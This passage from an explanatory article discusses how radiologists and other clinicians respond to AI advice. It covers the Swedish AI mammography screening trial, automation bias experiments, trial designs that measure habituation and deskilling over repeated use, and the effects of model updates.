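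The rise from 73.8% to 80.5% came mostly from additional cancers found at screening. The AI group had 76 more of these but only about 11 fewer interval cancers (the rates imply about 82, against 93 in the other group). Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, in which case the women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, although Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade tumours still confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that none of the trial's published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

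### Why the result does not show that a radiologist can judge one prediction

A screening service can use these results without knowing why the arrangement works. The trial compared two complete procedures, so it cannot separate the effects of the score, the marks, the instructions about flagged examinations and the use of two readers for high-risk cases. It also didn't measure whether a single radiologist can tell a correct AI prediction from a wrong one. That would have required separate results for correct and wrong predictions, as in the tests with planted errors.

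The interim figures give some evidence about false alarms. The AI flagged 490 examinations as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 (72%) had cancer. As with detained defendants, nobody immediately learned whether the other 301 had cancer. But some missed cancers later appear as interval cancers, and the whole AI group had only about 82 of those. Even if all 82 had been among the 301 women, only about 27% of the rejected flags would have been correct. So, apart from cancers that took longer to appear, the radiologists were good at deciding which flags to follow.

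However, two radiologists read every flagged examination and could discuss it at a consensus meeting, so neither had to check these predictions alone. They could also look at the area the AI had marked. A mark on a visible tumour shows the radiologist where to look for the evidence, a little like the highlighted path in a maze.

When the score is low, the radiologist has nothing similar to inspect. If the AI misses a tumour, a single radiologist must find it after seeing a score that suggests there is nothing to find. The radiologists found six cancers among 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. There may have been few others to find, or the reassuring scores may have led the radiologists to look less carefully. Lång and colleagues cite earlier research in which the same version of the AI had given a score of 10 to only 45% of interval cancers.

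The researchers did not run the AI on the control group's mammograms during the trial, but they are now doing so, as Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. They can then compare how radiologists performed with and without the scores on low-risk and high-risk examinations. They are also reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible on the earlier images.

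Radiologists seem to have been more reluctant to act on an AI's flag in another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists first read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Radiologists then held a consensus discussion about every woman whom a radiologist or the AI had flagged. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI, and 22% of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 14.2% of the women flagged by only one radiologist, and 3.4% of those recalled had cancer. Per 1,000 flags, that is about ten cancers from 46 recalls for the AI and five cancers from 142 recalls for a single radiologist. The radiologists may have been right to reject most of the AI's other flags, but they appear to have required stronger evidence to act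 on a flag from the AI than on one from a colleague.

### Why wrong suggestions did more harm in the laboratory

The Swedish results look very different from those in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), where even very experienced radiologists were right on fewer than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The two studies gave radiologists different tasks. In the 2023 experiment, they chose a category on a standard scale of suspicion. A supposed AI suggested a category, which they could check only by assessing the mammogram themselves. In the Swedish trial, they only decided whether to recall a woman, and the AI could point to a particular place on the image.

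Dratsch and colleagues reported the results for wrong suggestions separately, whereas the Swedish trial reported averages over all women, which can hide a few cases in which the AI misled someone. But Dratsch and colleagues planted so many errors that their experiment could not predict the average effect of a good system, and its readings had no consequences for patients.

A later experiment came closer to testing what happens when an AI misses a tumour. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's public screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, as they read 60 mammograms with and without AI. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that when the AI missed a cancer, the readers found it 71% of the time without the AI and 39% with it. But when the AI marked something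 harmless, they correctly cleared 21% of the women without the AI and 39% with it.

This fits the Swedish figures, in which radiologists rejected most flags without missing many cancers. Radiologists may still find fewer of the cancers the AI misses, but this loss may be small compared with the overall benefit. Suppose an AI marks 90 out of 100 cancers. At Taib's rates, radiologists would find about four of the ten unmarked cancers with the AI and seven without it. The benefit would outweigh this loss if the AI helped them find at least four more of the 90 it marked. A trial would measure the overall benefit but would not identify the three women whose cancers radiologists would have found without the AI.

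### Four effects of repeated use

An average over all cases can also hide changes over time. Radiologists in the Swedish trial worked with the AI for up to 20 months. In that time, they could have learned when it was reliable, begun to follow it automatically, or become worse at reading mammograms without it.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which at least some people used an algorithm more than once. Only 51 (19%) examined whether the algorithm's effect changed with use or continued after researchers took the algorithm away. Wang and Baiocchi used an AI tool to search for and screen the papers, then checked by hand the information it extracted. They set out to review randomized trials, but 21 of the 274 only compared the same people's decisions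 before and after they received the algorithm's help.

They define four effects, which an invented example can illustrate. Suppose a trial of an AI system lasts three months and researchers measure doctors' accuracy in the third month:

| Months 1 and 2 | Month 3 | Accuracy in month 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | Without AI | 70% |
| Without AI | With AI | 80% |
| With AI | With AI | 76% |
| With AI | Without AI | 67% |

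- The *global effect* compares doctors who have always had the AI with doctors who have never had it: 76 − 70 = +6 points.
- The *immediate effect* compares doctors using it for the first time with doctors who have never had it: 80 − 70 = +10 points.
- The *habituation effect* compares doctors who have always had it with doctors using it for the first time: 76 − 80 = −4 points.
- The *skilling effect* compares doctors who have just lost it with doctors who have never had it: 67 − 70 = −3 points.

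The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A trial that measured only the global effect would show a gain of six points. The hospital would not learn that the gain had been ten points for new users, or that doctors would do worse than before if the system broke down.

The effects can also suggest what to change. If an AI harms decisions at first but helps after some practice, the hospital could have doctors practise on past cases before using it on patients. If it helps at first and then helps less, doctors may have started to follow it automatically or to ignore it. The habituation effect is negative either way, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors to find out which.

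The global effect can change during a trial for reasons other than habituation. Suppose the AI improves accuracy by 12 points in the first month but only 6 in the third. Habituation accounts for 4 points of the fall. The other 2 come from a fall in the immediate effect, from 12 points to 10, even for doctors with no previous exposure, perhaps because they now have more experience or see different patients.

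### Staggered starts and stops

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose assigning people at random to start or stop using the algorithm at different times. A three-month trial would need six groups:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | AI | AI | AI |
| Never | No AI | No AI | No AI |
| Starts in month 2 | No AI | AI | AI |
| Starts in month 3 | No AI | No AI | AI |
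| Stops in month 2 | AI | No AI | No AI |
| Stops in month 3 | AI | AI | No AI |

In the example, four of these groups have month 3 accuracies of 70% ("never"), 80% ("starts in month 3"), 76% ("always") and 67% ("stops in month 3"). All the comparisons are within the same month, so a change in the patients or the season affects every group.

The staggered design needs many participants, because each comparison uses only some of them. Wang and Baiocchi compared it with a design that randomly switches the algorithm on and off between cases, using simulations in which people followed the algorithm more as they used it. The staggered design needed at least about 175 decision-makers to give the better estimate of the global effect if behaviour changed a lot, and about 3,700 if it changed little. Half of the trials in their review had 89 or fewer. The Swedish trial had 16 radiologists, so six groups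 would have had two or three each.

The method also assumes that participants don't influence one another. Doctors in the same department may well discuss the AI, in which case researchers might have to assign whole hospitals to each group.

### How switching the AI on and off can bias a trial

A trial is cheaper if it gives the same people the algorithm's advice in some cases and withholds it in others. In Wang and Baiocchi's review, 46 trials were designed this way. But someone who sees the advice in only half of their cases may never adapt to it as fully as someone who sees it every time.

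For example, suppose doctors answer a yes/no question with help from an AI that is right 90% of the time. Without it, they would give the same answer as the AI in 60% of cases. They agree with it more when they first see its advice, and more still as they get used to it, but never become better at telling when it is right:

| | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Never have the AI | 60% | 58% |
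| Have it in every case, after long use | 90% | 82% |
| Have it in half of cases, after long use (in those cases) | 80% | 74% |

Introducing the AI for every case would raise accuracy by 24 points, but the trial would report only 16. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, the shortfall in a long trial is

(1 − p) × (2a − 1) × b

where p is the share of cases with advice, a is the AI's accuracy, and b is how much full exposure raises agreement beyond its first effect. Here this is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, or eight points. Growing deference improves accuracy in this example only because the AI is so often right.

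A trial that shows doctors the AI's advice half the time will exaggerate its long-term benefit if they become tired of mistaken alerts and start to ignore it. The trial will underestimate the benefit if they gradually learn which advice to trust.

All three calculations assume that using the AI doesn't change how doctors decide without it. If it weakens their unaided judgement, they will do worse in the cases without AI than if they had never used it, and the AI will look better than it is. In Dane County, where the same judges alternated between deciding with and without the score, Imai and others tested whether earlier scores affected later decisions. They found no sign of an effect, but Wang and Baiocchi note that the test may have been too weak to detect one.

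The Swedish trial has a similar weakness. Before each reading session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people read with and without AI throughout. With AI, they found 20% more cancers among the first 80,000 women and 29% more among all the women in the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the AI and coming to trust it.

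Subtracting the interim counts from the full ones gives rough figures for the last 26,000 women. Radiologists found 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, up from 6.1 in the interim results, and 4.6 in the control group, down from 5.1. The AI's advantage was therefore about 57%. The rise could have come from radiologists learning to use the AI, and the fall from radiologists getting worse at reading without it. But a change in the AI's advantage at least this large would happen by chance about one time in six, so the figures are weak evidence for either explanation.

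### Evidence on lost skill

*Augmentation or erosion?* found only one study that directly measured whether doctors become worse at working without AI after using it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. They looked only at procedures done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

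The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after adjustment for other recorded differences.

The study was observational, so it cannot show that the AI caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways nobody recorded, and something else may have changed between the two periods. To measure a skilling effect as Wang and Baiocchi define it, the researchers would have needed similar doctors who had never used the AI, working in the same months. The study also cannot show whether the fall was permanent. Doctors may have lost some ability to spot adenomas, or paid less attention because they were used to the AI alerting them.

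Even a real loss of this size would not necessarily outweigh the AI's benefits. In two randomized trials that the review describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found adenomas by about 9 and 14 percentage points. A doctor who gained that much with AI and lost six points without it would still find adenomas in more patients overall if they used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. This is a rough estimate because the figures come from different doctors and patients. The loss would matter most in clinics where AI is available only some of the time.

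Using an algorithm can also improve unaided decisions. Green and Chen's participants made better bail predictions on their own, before seeing the score for a case, apparently because they had learned from earlier scores. They were laypeople who started with little experience, whereas the Polish doctors may have been losing a skill they already had.

### When the model is updated

The Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara, and its final results appeared almost five years after the first women took part. A hospital that buys the system now may get a different version.

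Lång and colleagues are storing the trial's mammograms so that they can run newer versions of the algorithm on them. This will show which mammograms a new version would assign to one radiologist and which to two, whether it would have flagged the cancers that doctors later diagnosed, and how it would change the workload. The developer had set the scale so that about 10% of examinations would score 10, but only 7.2% did in the trial. If an update raised this to 10%, radiologists would do about three more second readings per 100 women.

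The stored images cannot show how radiologists will respond to the new version. Suppose radiologists are right in 95% of cases when the AI is right, and in 60% when it is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, their overall accuracy is 91.5%. Now suppose an update halves the AI's errors, but radiologists are right in only 30% of the cases it gets wrong, because they check less carefully or don't recognise the new kinds of error. Their overall accuracy would rise only to 91.8%.

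An update could also make the AI worse without anyone noticing. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced readers who are used to a good system might overlook a change in its performance. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. Such a test measures the accuracy of the AI alone. To learn how its radiologists respond to the AI's errors, a hospital could give them images that the new version gets wrong, as in the tests with planted errors.

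Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays the same throughout the trial. If an update changes it halfway, the long-term users will have formed their habits with the old version, so comparing them with new users no longer shows how people adapt to the version the hospital will keep. The problem is greater with language models, because their answers depend on how each person uses them and can change as the model gathers information about that person.

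After an update, a screening service could monitor how many women its radiologists recall. The Swedish researchers did this during their trial, because a fall in recalls could have meant that radiologists were missing cancers. The rate of interval cancers would be a better check, but these cancers take up to two years to appear, and by then the developer may have released another version.
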